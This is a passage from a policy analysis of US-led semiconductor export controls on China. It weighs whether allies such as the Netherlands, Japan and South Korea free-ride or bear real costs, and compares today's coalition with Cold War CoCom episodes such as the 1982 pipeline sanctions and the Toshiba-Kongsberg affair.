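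A better test of whether the United States could defend Taiwan alone would change only Japan's decision and repeat the war game many times, with different teams and current, classified figures for missiles. If American forces still stopped the landing from Guam and the sea, and could go on fighting for months, the claim would be credible. The public war games suggest they could not. In shipbuilding, the Trump administration has in effect accepted that it needs help, since much of the investment that South Korea promised is for that industry.

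## Do allies free-ride, or do they pay more than their share?

The United States probably needs its allies both to keep chipmaking tools from China and to defend Taiwan, and many people in Washington think the allies give too little help. They complain mainly that American toolmakers stop selling to a blacklisted Chinese chipmaker while Dutch and Japanese toolmakers carry on. The allies answer that they have lost business and suffered Chinese retaliation because of rules Washington wrote. Both sides have evidence, but it concerns different companies and different kinds of cost. A full account would also include Taiwan's defence budget and the subsidies allies pay for new factories.

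### Sales to blacklisted chipmakers

The most detailed figures come from the House Select Committee on the CCP, a bipartisan US congressional committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party. It spent 11 months collecting sales data from the five leading toolmakers, which supply an estimated 80–85% of the world's chipmaking equipment: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States, ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. In October 2025 the committee reported that Chinese customers had spent $38 billion with the five companies in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. This was 39% of the companies' revenue.

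The committee then looked at sales to Chinese companies that were on an American blacklist at the time. The three American toolmakers' sales to these customers fell by 56% between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million. The combined sales of ASML and Tokyo Electron to such customers more than tripled, and in 2024 ASML sold them $2.98 billion of equipment and Tokyo Electron $1.23 billion. The committee did not allege that any of this was illegal, since Dutch and Japanese companies mostly did not need American licences. But it does look like free-riding, because American companies gave up customers that allied companies kept.

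On these figures, the American companies lost about $1 billion a year in sales to blacklisted customers, while ASML and Tokyo Electron gained at least $2.8 billion. Most of that gain cannot have come from orders the American companies lost, so it looks less like backfilling, the taking over of sales that others have given up. Tokyo Electron is more likely to have backfilled than ASML, because it competes directly with the American companies.

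Some of the increase also comes from the growth of the blacklist. The United States listed the memory maker YMTC in December 2022. If a toolmaker sold YMTC the same amount in 2022 and 2023, almost none of the 2022 sales would count as sales to a blacklisted company, but all of the 2023 sales would. An ally that kept the same customers would therefore seem to sell more to blacklisted companies as the list grew. American critics can reply that they object to allies keeping those customers.

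The American companies look less restrained if the count includes customers that the United States blacklisted only later. Chinese companies blacklisted by February 2025 provided 20% of 2024 revenue at two of the American toolmakers, and 19% at ASML and Tokyo Electron combined. Lam's sales to customers already on a list fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024, but its sales to the wider group rose by $2 billion. The committee suspects that Lam replaced blacklisted customers with others that were taking over their role.

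The American companies also depended on China about as much as the allied ones did. China provided 44% of Tokyo Electron's revenue in 2024, 42% of Lam's, 41% of KLA's, and 36% each for ASML and Applied Materials, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (2025). So the charge of unequal sacrifice holds for sales to customers already blacklisted, about $5 billion of the $38 billion. For the rest, companies from all three countries were selling China as much as their governments allowed. The committee's partial figures for early 2025 suggest that ASML and Tokyo Electron had begun selling somewhat less to blacklisted customers, though still more than in 2022.

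### Who gained when Washington tightened its rules

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study by economists at the European Commission's research centre, also gives some support to the American complaint. It examines how four rounds of American controls between 2020 and 2023 changed exports to China, using monthly trade figures from January 2017 to August 2024 for 32 semiconductor products exported by the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia. The study compares exports of the controlled products to China with exports of the same products to other countries, and with exports of uncontrolled semiconductor products to China. This filters out other causes, such as a worldwide boom in chipmaking tools or a general slump in Chinese trade.

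The controls cut American chip exports to China by at least 21%. American equipment exports did not change measurably, but the other economies' equipment exports to China rose by 66%, or about $11.5 billion a year. The increase was 139% for the EU, 94% for Singapore and 65% for Japan. The estimate comes from the European Commission's own researchers, so Europeans cannot easily dismiss it as American lobbying.

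But the method cannot fully separate the effect of American controls from a surge in Chinese demand for the controlled tools, which Chinese factories were stockpiling because they expected Dutch and Japanese restrictions. The estimates are consistent with such a surge. The estimated increase in the other economies' equipment exports was 28% for the October 2022 controls and 74% for those of November 2023, when the allies were introducing their own rules. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in Chinese demand for broader groups of products, the overall estimate fell from 66% to about 37%.

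Trade figures also record where a tool was shipped from, not who owns the company that made it. Singapore's gain, for example, probably includes revenue of Applied Materials, which manufactures there. If American equipment exports did not fall, allied companies are unlikely to have taken much business from American factories. It seems more likely that fear of future controls created extra demand, which toolmakers from several countries met. Both the allies and American companies profited from American policy in those years.

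Taiwan was the only one of the six economies whose chip and equipment exports to China both fell, chips by 26% and equipment by 38%. Bonnet and colleagues attribute this to TSMC's close ties with American chip designers. Taiwan also relied on American protection, so it had less freedom than the EU or Japan to let its companies take advantage of the controls.

### What ASML has given up

Dutch complaints about lost business are hard to check, partly because sources put China's share of ASML's 2025 sales at 27%, 29% or 33%. According to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, the 33% is a share of net system sales, which include machines but not servicing or upgrades. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* puts net system sales at €24.5 billion, so machine sales to China came to about €8.1 billion. Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) also gives 33%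 but calls it a share of total sales, which would put sales to China at €10.8 billion.

The 29% is probably China's share of ASML's total net sales, including servicing. In 2024 China took more than 40% of ASML's machine sales, according to NL Times' *Chip equipment maker ASML predicts lower sales in China*, but the House committee puts China's share of all revenue at 36%. If the gap was similar in 2025, 33% of machine sales would correspond to about 29% of total sales, or €9.5 billion. The 27% matches the figure TrendForce reported for the second quarter of 2025 alone.

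On any of these measures, ASML did well in China in 2025. In July it had forecast that China would provide about 25% of its sales for the year, and its total sales grew by 15.6%. The decline began in the first quarter of 2026, when China's share fell to 19%. Caixin Global's *ASML's China Sales Slump as Export Curbs Bite* (2026) links the drop to American export controls, but ASML had already predicted it in October 2025, reasoning that Chinese customers had bought so much in the previous two years. If China provides 20% of the €34–39 billion in sales that ASML originally forecast for 2026, its sales there will be roughly €2 billion lower than in 2025. ASML has since raised its forecast, so the fall may be smaller.

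The restrictions have changed what ASML can sell to China. After the Dutch government restricted the 2050i and 2100i, two of the company's best immersion DUV machines, Chinese orders for them dropped to zero. But Chinese orders for the older, less advanced 1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, making up for at least some of the lost sales until the Dutch licensing rules of September 2024 closed much of that loophole.

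The biggest Dutch contribution, keeping EUV machines out of China, doesn't appear in these figures because trade statistics include only sales that took place. Each machine costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so even a few orders a year would have brought in a lot of money. But ASML may have lost much less than that, because it could sell its limited output to other customers. Peter Wennink, then its chief executive, said that if China were excluded from growth, "the fabs would be built somewhere else" and ASML's outlook for 2030 would not change much. His successors are more worried about a servicing ban. Both views are plausible, because chipmakers can build new factories in other countries over several years but can't move the machines already in China.

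### South Korea's memory exports

South Korea has more to lose from controls on chips than on tools. In 2022, about 72% of its memory chip exports went to China, including Hong Kong. Kim and Cho (2024), in *The Impact of US Export Controls on Korean Semiconductor Exports*, studied Korean customs data from January 2018 to March 2024. They matched the goods on the American control lists to detailed Korean product codes, then compared exports of those goods to China with exports to other destinations, before and after three rounds of American controls.

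Kim and Cho found that the October 2022 controls reduced South Korea's semiconductor exports to China by 13.7%, and its memory exports by 31.9%. The number of memory chips it sold there did not change significantly, but their average price fell by 34.6%. They conclude that Korean companies moved to cheaper chips that the controls did not cover. They found no significant fall after the 2020 or 2023 controls, although an earlier study they cite found that both South Korean and Taiwanese chip exports to China fell after August 2020.

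The researchers could not clearly separate restricted chips from unrestricted ones, because about 92% of South Korea's chip exports to China fell under product codes linked to the American control lists. Some of the fall in exports may reflect weaker Chinese demand for expensive memory. When the researchers ignored the control lists, the estimated fall in memory exports was smaller, as one would expect if the controls were the cause, but the fall for all semiconductors was larger. The study also does not show whether the companies sold their better chips elsewhere at a good price. Because the AI boom was driving demand for high-bandwidth memory, they may have lost less profit than the export figures suggest. The data end before the United States imposed controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024.

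### What investors thought American suppliers lost

The best-known estimate of American losses comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024), a study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. When Chinese companies became subject to export controls, their American suppliers stopped selling to them, as the government intended, but had trouble finding new customers at home or in friendly countries. Crosignani and colleagues estimate that the affected suppliers lost $130 billion in market value. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Have Real Costs for U.S. Companies, Report Finds* puts the average loss at $857 million per supplier, which implies about 150 suppliers. CEPA's *US-China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* adds that bank lending to the suppliers fell, as did their profits and employment.

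The $130 billion fall in market value is not comparable with the allies' lost sales, because it reflects what investors expect companies to lose over many years, and those expectations may prove wrong. The study also covers American suppliers of various technologies, and Dutch, Japanese and Korean companies would have to be studied the same way before anyone could say who had lost more.

The study also does not show how much of the American loss went to allied competitors. This matters to supporters of the controls. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to one of the study's authors, argues that American companies' position relative to foreign ones matters more than their lost profits. If nobody sells to a Chinese customer, an American toolmaker loses revenue but does not fall behind its rivals. If Tokyo Electron takes the order, the American company loses the revenue and falls behind a rival,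 and China still gets the tool.

### Nexperia and the cost of Chinese retaliation

China's retaliation against American controls can also hurt allies. The Nexperia dispute is the clearest recent case, although the company makes simple chips for cars, not the advanced ones used in AI. Nexperia is based in the Netherlands, but the Chinese group Wingtech bought it in 2018, and more than 70% of its chips pass through China for assembly, testing or packaging.

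The United States blacklisted Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, in December 2024. The restrictions began to apply to Nexperia in September 2025, when the US Commerce Department extended them to any company at least half owned by a blacklisted one. At the end of that month the Dutch government used a Cold War emergency law to take control of Nexperia, and in October an Amsterdam court suspended its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. The government denied acting under American pressure. But according to *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (Tan 2026), court documents show that Dutch officials had told the company it might get an exemption from the American rule if it removed Zhang.

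China then blocked exports of Nexperia's chips from its Chinese plant. Carmakers could not easily switch to other suppliers, because a chip for an airbag or a lighting system has to meet strict reliability standards. Volvo and Volkswagen warned that they might have to close factories, and Honda stopped making some cars.

At the end of October Donald Trump and Xi Jinping settled their countries' part of the dispute directly by agreeing to a truce. Washington suspended the ownership rule for a year and reduced tariffs. China paused its new controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, and promised to restrict chemicals used to make fentanyl. It also began to allow exports of Nexperia's chips again. In November the Dutch government gave up control of the company as a "show of goodwill", according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor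 chipmaker Nexperia*. Even so, European carmakers did not find a way to work around the shortage until January 2026, according to Tan.

The company remained divided. Its Chinese arm complained that headquarters had stopped sending it wafers, and headquarters replied that the Chinese arm was ignoring instructions. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered an investigation and kept Zhang suspended. In November Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and its own Chinese arm for damages it estimated at $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

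Later that month the court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in Chinese courts or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the order had no force in China, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia are now looking for investors. Wingtech says these officials have proposed separating the Chinese operations from the rest, but the officials deny planning to break up the company.

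It is debatable how much of this cost should count as a Dutch contribution to American policy. The American ownership rule made the matter urgent, and the carmakers that suffered had no say in the rule. But the Europeans had their own worries about Nexperia. In 2022 Britain ordered it to sell most of a Welsh chip factory it had taken over the year before, and the Amsterdam court found that the company had mishandled a conflict of interest. Without the American rule, the Dutch government might still have intervened eventually, though probably not in the same week.

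China's retaliatory rare-earth controls threatened American manufacturers as well as ASML, which needs rare earths for critical components, and suspending the controls under the truce helped both. But the United States could offer to lower tariffs and delay its own rule in return for relief, while the Netherlands could offer little except to undo what it had just done.

### Does Washington keep its own rules?

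Tan argues that the United States does not give up sales to China as its allies do, citing the Trump administration's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 processor there. TSMC makes the H200 with EUV machines from the Dutch company ASML. Nvidia could therefore sell China a chip made with machines that ASML may not sell there, which Tan thinks makes burden-sharing look like "a one-way street".

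American officials could defend treating machines and chips differently, because a machine goes on producing chips for years after it is sold. Allies also earn something from the chip sales, since TSMC makes the processor and South Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. But the Dutch bear the cost of the machine ban and get little from a chip licence. Washington also can't claim that an ally would have sold the chips if it had refused, because American companies lead the market for the best AI chips.

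By December 2026 the H200 permission mattered less than it had a year earlier. American officials were still licensing H200 sales case by case, but Nvidia had stopped making them and told investors to expect no revenue from China. Eastland puts Nvidia's remaining sales of less advanced chips in the region at $2.4 billion for the latest quarter, which is about as much as ASML's machine sales to China in an average quarter of 2025.

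American policy could still change in either direction. The AI Overwatch Act's temporary ban is aimed at Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips, so officials might still be able to license the H200, which is one generation older. The bill would also restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad, which a Commerce Department rule began to limit in November. But in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to drop a bill that would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips. Allies have reason to wait for the final law before assuming that Washington has stopped making exceptions.

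The United States has made exceptions for tools too. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its blacklisted affiliates. American officials approved 110 and refused 22. The rest were still pending or had been sent back without a decision. A second toolmaker obtained 39 of the 66 licences it requested. The committee thinks the approved tools were very likely not advanced. When the United States blacklisted SMIC, it said it would judge many applications individually. The Dutch government defends its own licensing policy in almost the same terms.

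### Who bears which cost

These losses cannot be added together, because some are sales, some are estimated changes in exports and one is a fall in share prices. A company that loses a sale also saves the cost of making the product, and it may find another buyer. The American economy is also more than twenty times as large as the Dutch one, so a loss of $1 billion matters much more to the Netherlands.

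Up to 2024, the controls had not clearly hurt any country's toolmakers overall, because Chinese stockpiling raised sales for all five. The strongest evidence that allies free-ride is in sales to blacklisted customers, especially Tokyo Electron's. The clearest allied losses are in Taiwanese and South Korean exports and in the European and Japanese car industries, and the debate over toolmakers tends to leave these losses out.

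| Who bears the cost | Kind of cost | Best evidence | Missing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| American toolmakers | Lost sales to blacklisted customers | Down 56% between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million (House Select Committee on the CCP) | How much of this business went to allied competitors |
| American technology suppliers generally | Lower market value | $130 billion (Crosignani and colleagues) | The same estimate for allied companies |
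| ASML | No EUV sales to China, and none of its better DUV machines | Chinese orders for the 2050i and 2100i fell to zero (House Select Committee on the CCP) | What China would have bought, and the profit lost after sales to other customers |
| Tokyo Electron | Lost sales of tools that Japan controls | No clear overall loss; 44% of revenue came from China in 2024 (House Select Committee on the CCP) | Sales in China by type of tool, before and after Japan's 2023 rules |
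| South Korean memory makers | Cheaper exports to China | Value of memory exports down 31.9% after October 2022 (Kim and Cho) | Sales of the better chips elsewhere, and the effect of the December 2024 controls |
| Taiwanese exporters | Lower exports to China | Chips down 26%, equipment down 38% (Bonnet and colleagues) | Lost profit, and how much other customers made up for it |
| European and Japanese carmakers | Chip shortage caused by Chinese retaliation | Honda halted some production (The Independent) | Total lost output, and how much of it was due to the American ownership rule |
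| Nvidia | Lost sales of advanced AI chips | H200 sales to China stopped by late 2026 (Eastland) | What China would have bought without American or Chinese restrictions |

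## Do threats or payments keep allies in a control regime?

Few allies that bear these costs have received any money for them. The allies have kept to the controls for other reasons, including American threats, smaller favours and their own wariness of China. The Cold War is the longest test of such inducements, because the United States spent more than forty years persuading its allies not to sell advanced technology to the Soviet Union.

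### CoCom and its early leverage

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in January 1950 with the United States and six West European members. West Germany and Canada joined within months and Japan in 1953, and by 1991 it had 17 members. They met in Paris without a treaty and perhaps without any written agreement, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The committee's decisions were not legally binding, and it could not punish a member that ignored them. Secrecy helped hold it together, since publicity might have forced some governments to leave.

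CoCom kept separate lists for weapons, nuclear goods and industrial goods with military uses. Members argued mostly about the industrial list. Every few years they proposed additions and deletions. Each change needed unanimity, which in practice meant that no member objected, as the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explains. A reluctant member could therefore keep an item off the list. But once an item was listed, any member could block another's request to sell it, so the United States could veto its allies' sales of listed goods, which it cannot do under the Wassenaar Arrangement.

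American aid gave Washington great influence at first. In 1949 the United States sent Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. Under the Battle Act, the United States threatened to end aid to any country that sold embargoed goods to the communist bloc, but no president ever carried out the threat. The law allowed waivers, and CoCom's approval of a sale gave the president grounds for one.

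The embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and fell to 118 by July 1958. By 1955, trade with the East was worth more to Western Europe than American aid. A special committee applied stricter controls to China than those on the Soviet Union. It closed in 1957 because Britain, France and the United States disagreed about how strict the China controls should be (Fischer, *Silicon Curtain*, 2023). The United States alone kept tougher rules on China until the 1970s.

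CoCom lasted until 1994, nearly four decades after aid had lost most of its influence on members. In 1979 the European members and Japan still thought CoCom useful. This suggests that a shared fear of the Soviet Union could keep allies to a fairly short list of controlled exports without much payment, but not to the longer list Washington wanted.

In the 1980s the United States also offered countries outside CoCom easier licensing for American technology if they adopted similar controls. It granted this in stages as each country improved its checks on exports and re-exports. By 1990 Switzerland and Finland had received almost every benefit on offer. According to the National Academies, the other CoCom members offered these countries no common reward for cooperating and imposed no real penalty for refusing. The United States gave up very little, because it was only easing its own licensing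 restrictions.

### What CoCom delayed and what leaked

Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. He had an interest in the answer, but independent research also suggests that the embargo probably slowed the Soviet military. In *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Texas National Security Review), Lind and Mastanduno (2025) find it hard to separate this effect from the failings of the Soviet economy. Soviet managers had little reason to risk missing their production quotas by trying new methods, so factories made poor use even of the technology that spies stole.

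In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that the Soviets had acquired about 75% of their militarily significant Western technology through intelligence operations. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

Members also weakened the embargo legally, by requesting exceptions. The value of the sales CoCom approved this way rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. The United States had pressed for the controls and wanted the strictest rules, but it made about half of all the requests, largely because its companies led the market for computers. It was unrealistic to expect allies to show more restraint, and some ignored the rules altogether.

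### The pipeline sanctions of 1982

The biggest fight over American threats was about a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European companies had agreed to supply compressors for it, using rotors made by General Electric or under its license. West European governments wanted the gas so they could depend less on Middle Eastern oil, and they wanted the orders to support struggling industries. The Reagan administration feared that the gas would make its allies vulnerable to Soviet pressure and earn Moscow money to buy Western technology.

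After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, Ronald Reagan banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. This stopped General Electric from exporting $175 million of rotors and other parts, but a French company, Alsthom-Atlantique, could make rotors under a General Electric licence. On 18 June 1982 Reagan therefore extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using American licences, even for contracts they had already signed. The White House (1982) said the aim was reconciliation in Poland, so the allies would have to give up sales for a purpose CoCom had never adopted.

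The allies responded by ordering their companies to disobey, according to *Soviet Gas Pipeline*, a brief for Congress (Hardt and Gold, 1982). France told its companies in July to deliver on schedule, and Italy promised that its contracts would stand. In August Britain used a 1980 law against foreign interference in trade to order four companies to honour theirs. Dresser France was in the worst position, because its parent company in Dallas told it to stop work. The French government then requisitioned its services under a 1959 law, and three compressors left Le Havre for the Soviet Union.

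Washington cut off two French companies, Dresser France and Creusot-Loire, from all American goods, services and technology. At the end of August four senior officials advised Reagan to soften the penalties. The later sanctions on Italian, British and West German companies covered only American oil and gas equipment and technology, and Washington imposed each one after the company had shipped.

The administration said its ban would delay the pipeline by up to two years. Edward Hewett, an economist at the Brookings Institution, thought a significant delay was unlikely because the Soviets could use the European turbines already available alongside their own. Lind and Mastanduno consider the embargo's effect on the Soviet Union negligible.

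On 9 November Reagan's advisers discussed what the threat had achieved, according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1982). George Shultz, the secretary of state, had negotiated a paper in which the allies agreed to sign no new Soviet gas contracts while they studied energy supplies, export credits and controls on high technology. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, said only the pain of the sanctions had brought the allies to agree. He wanted to suspend the June measures and keep the December ones until the studies produced firm commitments. Malcolm Baldrige, the commerce secretary, answered that the sanctions were at their most effective and would weaken as companies found ways round them. He also could not see how controlling American companies, but not European ones, gave Washington any leverage over Europe.

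Reagan lifted both sets of measures and wrote to Margaret Thatcher that he expected joint policies within months (*Reagan letter to Thatcher*, 1982). François Mitterrand, the French president, said that France was not a party to "what is perhaps not even an agreement" (NZPA-Reuter, *France remains apart from gasline accord*). Weinberger was probably right that the sanctions had made the talks more urgent, but the companies had kept delivering despite the United States' demand that they stop.

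In 2018, by contrast, many European companies left Iran despite the EU's Blocking Statute. Those companies risked losing the American market, while most of the companies in the pipeline dispute risked losing only one kind of American technology. A government's order to defy Washington seems to protect a company only when the company can survive the American penalty.

### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the anger of Congress

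In the other crisis, the companies broke a rule their own governments had accepted. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company just over half owned by Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union four computer-controlled milling machines for $17.4 million in 1981, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Each weighed more than 220 tonnes and could cut a ship's propeller by moving along nine axes at once. CoCom banned the export of machines with three or more independent axes, so Toshiba Machine told Japanese officials that it was exporting a simpler model. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computer controls under a similar pretence. In 1983, the Soviet Union bought four more machines, with five axes each, for $10.7 million.

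Toshiba Machine's equipment went to a shipyard in Leningrad and helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines. The company had earlier refused Soviet requests, but changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling similar machines. One seller's breach gave another a reason to stop holding back, which is how a weakest-link good fails. Norwegian police later found that French, British, Italian and West German companies had sold the Soviets 140 milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*.

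Japan acted on American evidence against Toshiba only after Congress became involved. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article in the CIA's internal journal, records that Tokyo rejected American allegations in the first half of 1986 and again that December, and denied involvement again early in 1987. It opened an investigation in April, after American press reports had stirred up Congress, and admitted the breach between May and July, while both houses were voting for sanctions. Congress was already angry about Japan's trade surplus, and the Senate's version of the sanctions would have banned all Toshiba products from the United States for two to five years.

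In July the Japanese trade minister flew to Washington to apologise. He promised heavier criminal penalties and better inspections, and said Japan would increase its export control staff from 40 to 80, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Sale 'Criminal,' Japanese Says* (1987). Japan also barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost the company an estimated $100 million or more in sales. In September the White House (1987) welcomed the reforms and opposed sanctions, arguing that the real problem was weak national controls.

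Congress imposed milder sanctions anyway, in a trade law of August 1988. For three years from December 1988, the United States banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company and barred federal agencies from buying from them or their parent companies, with some exceptions (White House 1988). Toshiba itself could still sell televisions and computers to Americans. The sanctions did not apply to the other European companies that the Norwegian police had named.

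The threat worked better than the punishment, since Japan had promised its main reforms more than a year before the sanctions began. Norway, which felt the danger directly, needed less threatening. Soviet submarines were off its coast, and its envoy in Washington called the damage to Norwegian security very severe. Norway began a serious investigation in February or March 1987, before interest in Congress picked up, though it was already under some pressure because the United States had presented its evidence to CoCom in January.

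The scandal also led to wider reform. In January 1988 CoCom's members agreed to tighten enforcement and shorten the list of controlled goods, as the Los Angeles Times' *Allies to Tighten Export Controls* reported. The shorter list helped the allies that wanted more trade, while the Americans got stricter enforcement of the controls that remained.

### Why it may be harder now

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom:

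- **Controls spread.** Civilian technology has military uses, presidents add sanctions to punish a rival's behaviour, and politicians compete to look tough. A longer list is harder to enforce and gives allies more reason to break it.
- **Technology leaks.** The Soviets got round the controls by smuggling, spying and buying through other countries. Chinese companies use the same methods and are much better at putting what they obtain to use.
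- **Controls cause quarrels among allies.** The United States tends to answer weak enforcement by applying its own law to allied companies, as it did in 1982.

They think conditions for cooperation are worse today than under CoCom. The Soviet army directly threatened most CoCom members, while the Netherlands and Germany are far from China and worry more about Russia. Trade with the Warsaw Pact was at most 10% of CoCom members' trade, but China is a leading market for every important supplier of chip technology and can retaliate by withholding minerals. CoCom also applied each decision to all its members at once. Washington now negotiates with one government at a time, and China stockpiles between agreements.

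Lind and Mastanduno do not think the last point justifies building a new multilateral regime, though supporters of one might. They expect that a formal body would force countries such as South Korea to choose publicly between the United States and China, and that some would decline to join. They may be too pessimistic, since CoCom met regularly and still kept quiet about what it did.

Some evidence from the satellite industry supports the warning that allied companies will stop using American parts. American firms' share of the world market fell from 63% to 41% between 1998 and 2005, after Washington tightened its controls on satellite technology, though other causes may have contributed.

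### The case that American leverage is greater

The best reply to this pessimism is that chip controls depend on far fewer suppliers than CoCom's controls did. CoCom's members had to agree on about 150 categories of goods, from metalworking machinery to chemicals, and neutral countries such as Sweden and Switzerland could supply some of them. Nearly all lithography machines come from the Netherlands and Japan, so the agreement of those two governments and the United States matters most.

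American penalties could also hurt more now than in 1982. Back then, the Soviets were already starting to build their own large turbines, and Alsthom-Atlantique had a licence to make the missing rotors, though Weinberger thought it would need two years to replace General Electric. Today, ASML has no other supplier for the EUV light sources it gets from San Diego, and hardly any chip factory can do without American tools or design software.

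Still, the American advantage is narrower than it used to be. Fischer cites an estimate that American companies and government agencies were the source of about 70% of the world's most advanced technology in the 1970s. Today the United States has strong leverage in a few parts of the supply chain, and allies hold some of the strongest positions themselves. American leverage is therefore most useful for keeping a short list of irreplaceable tools from China, and much less useful for enforcing the long lists that Lind and Mastanduno fear.

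### The present coalition, bargain by bargain

The coalition against China has no founding agreement like CoCom's. It has grown through a series of bargains, beginning with the American controls of 7 October 2022. Washington wanted to stop Chinese companies from making logic chips of 16 nanometres or below, working memory of 18 nanometres or below, and storage chips with 128 or more layers. According to CSIS, it acted before its allies because Chinese factories were buying equipment as fast as they could, and because it wanted to show that it would not ask allies to accept costs it refused to bear itself.

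Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC all had plants in China that needed American equipment. In one of its first favours to allies, Washington almost immediately gave South Korean and Taiwanese companies one-year permissions to keep buying it. The permissions were also a threat, because they had to be renewed. In February 2023 Alan Estevez, the official in charge of export controls, said that later permissions would probably cap how advanced the plants could become. Lind and Mastanduno think the permissions put the coalition's unity ahead of the embargo's effectiveness. That seems too harsh, because the rules were meant to stop production by Chinese-owned companies, and a Samsung plant in China does not give Huawei a factory.

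In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict advanced lithography and to stop their companies from replacing lost American sales. Some officials preferred to call it an "understanding", and the governments published no text. This discretion was a favour to the two allies because it gave China less reason to retaliate. CSIS credits the agreement to American respect for allied concerns. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed only "under significant duress", with American extraterritorial controls in the background. Both accounts could be true, since a government can threaten a partner privately and still help it save face.

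Japan and the Netherlands then wrote their own licensing rules, which took effect in the summer and autumn of 2023. That October the United States claimed authority over some ASML machines that the Dutch rules did not cover, by setting its threshold for American content in advanced lithography equipment at zero. The Biden administration also warned allies that it might use its most severe trade restrictions if ASML and Tokyo Electron kept giving China advanced technology. In September 2024 the Dutch took over the licensing of ASML's older immersion machines, and in return accepted a restriction that Washington had already imposed on them.

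The December 2024 rules turned that exchange into a general offer. The United States extended its foreign direct product rule to many more chipmaking tools, but exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands, which had similar controls. It did not exempt South Korea or Taiwan. As with the licensing benefits for Switzerland and Finland in the 1980s, Washington gave up nothing by offering the exemption, and the governments that received it valued it.

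The Dutch and Japanese have complied only in part. They license the tools they agreed to control, but their companies still service machines in China's advanced factories, despite pressure from the Trump administration since early 2025 to stop. The MATCH Act would replace this loose arrangement with a deadline. It would also repeat the pattern of 1987, when Congress made a threat and the administration told allies that the threat was not its idea.

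| Episode | American threat | Payment or favour | What the allies did | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom's early years | Loss of aid, never carried out | Large-scale aid; exceptions for some sales | Accepted a long list, then shortened it | Aid outweighed Eastern trade until 1955; CoCom lasted until 1994 |
| Stricter controls on China | Loss of aid | No separate payment | Complied at first, then returned to the Soviet list | About five years, to 1957 |
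| Pipeline, 1982 | Loss of American technology, mostly for oil and gas | End of sanctions in return for joint studies | Ordered companies to deliver | Five months |
| Toshiba-Kongsberg | Loss of the American market | None | Japan and Norway tightened their controls | Sanctions lasted three years, to December 1991 |
| Neutral countries, 1980s | Continued licensing delays | Easier access to American technology | Adopted CoCom-style controls to varying degrees | From 1986 to at least 1990 |
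| Chip controls since 2022 | American law applied to allied companies | Secrecy, waivers, exemptions | Licensed advanced tools but kept servicing them | Continuing |

### Threats or shared interest?

Six episodes, several of which overlap, cannot give a reliable estimate of how well threats work. Washington mostly threatens allies that already disagree with it, so a simple comparison makes threats look less effective than they are. A fully successful threat also leaves little evidence. Nobody can tell from the Battle Act's record whether allies complied because they feared losing aid or presidents avoided a confrontation by overlooking the allies' sales.

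Whether an ally complies may depend more on what is demanded than on the size of the threat. In 1987 Congress wanted Japan to enforce a rule that Japan had accepted decades earlier. In 1982 Reagan wanted the Europeans to break contracts they had signed, for a pipeline embargo they did not think would work. If so, getting the Dutch to catch smugglers or enforce their own licences should be fairly easy. A ban on servicing is closer to the 1982 demand, because the Dutch have never agreed to one and ASML has contracts to fulfil.

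The chip controls are the hardest case to interpret because the threats, the favours and allied worries about China all came at the same time. Dutch and Japanese cabinet papers from late 2022 might show what each government would have done without American pressure, but they could stay closed for a long time, as Reagan's letter to Thatcher did until 2000. If Washington relaxed its pressure before then, perhaps as part of a trade deal with Beijing, and the Dutch kept refusing the same licences, shared interest would be the better explanation for their cooperation.

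## Can allies rely on American cloud providers?

In cloud computing, unlike in lithography, the United States is both the lead state and the main holder state. Its allies depend on it for defence and for much of the computing used by their hospitals, banks and ministries. If Washington ordered an American provider to cut off a European customer, Europe would have no cloud service of its own to withhold in return.

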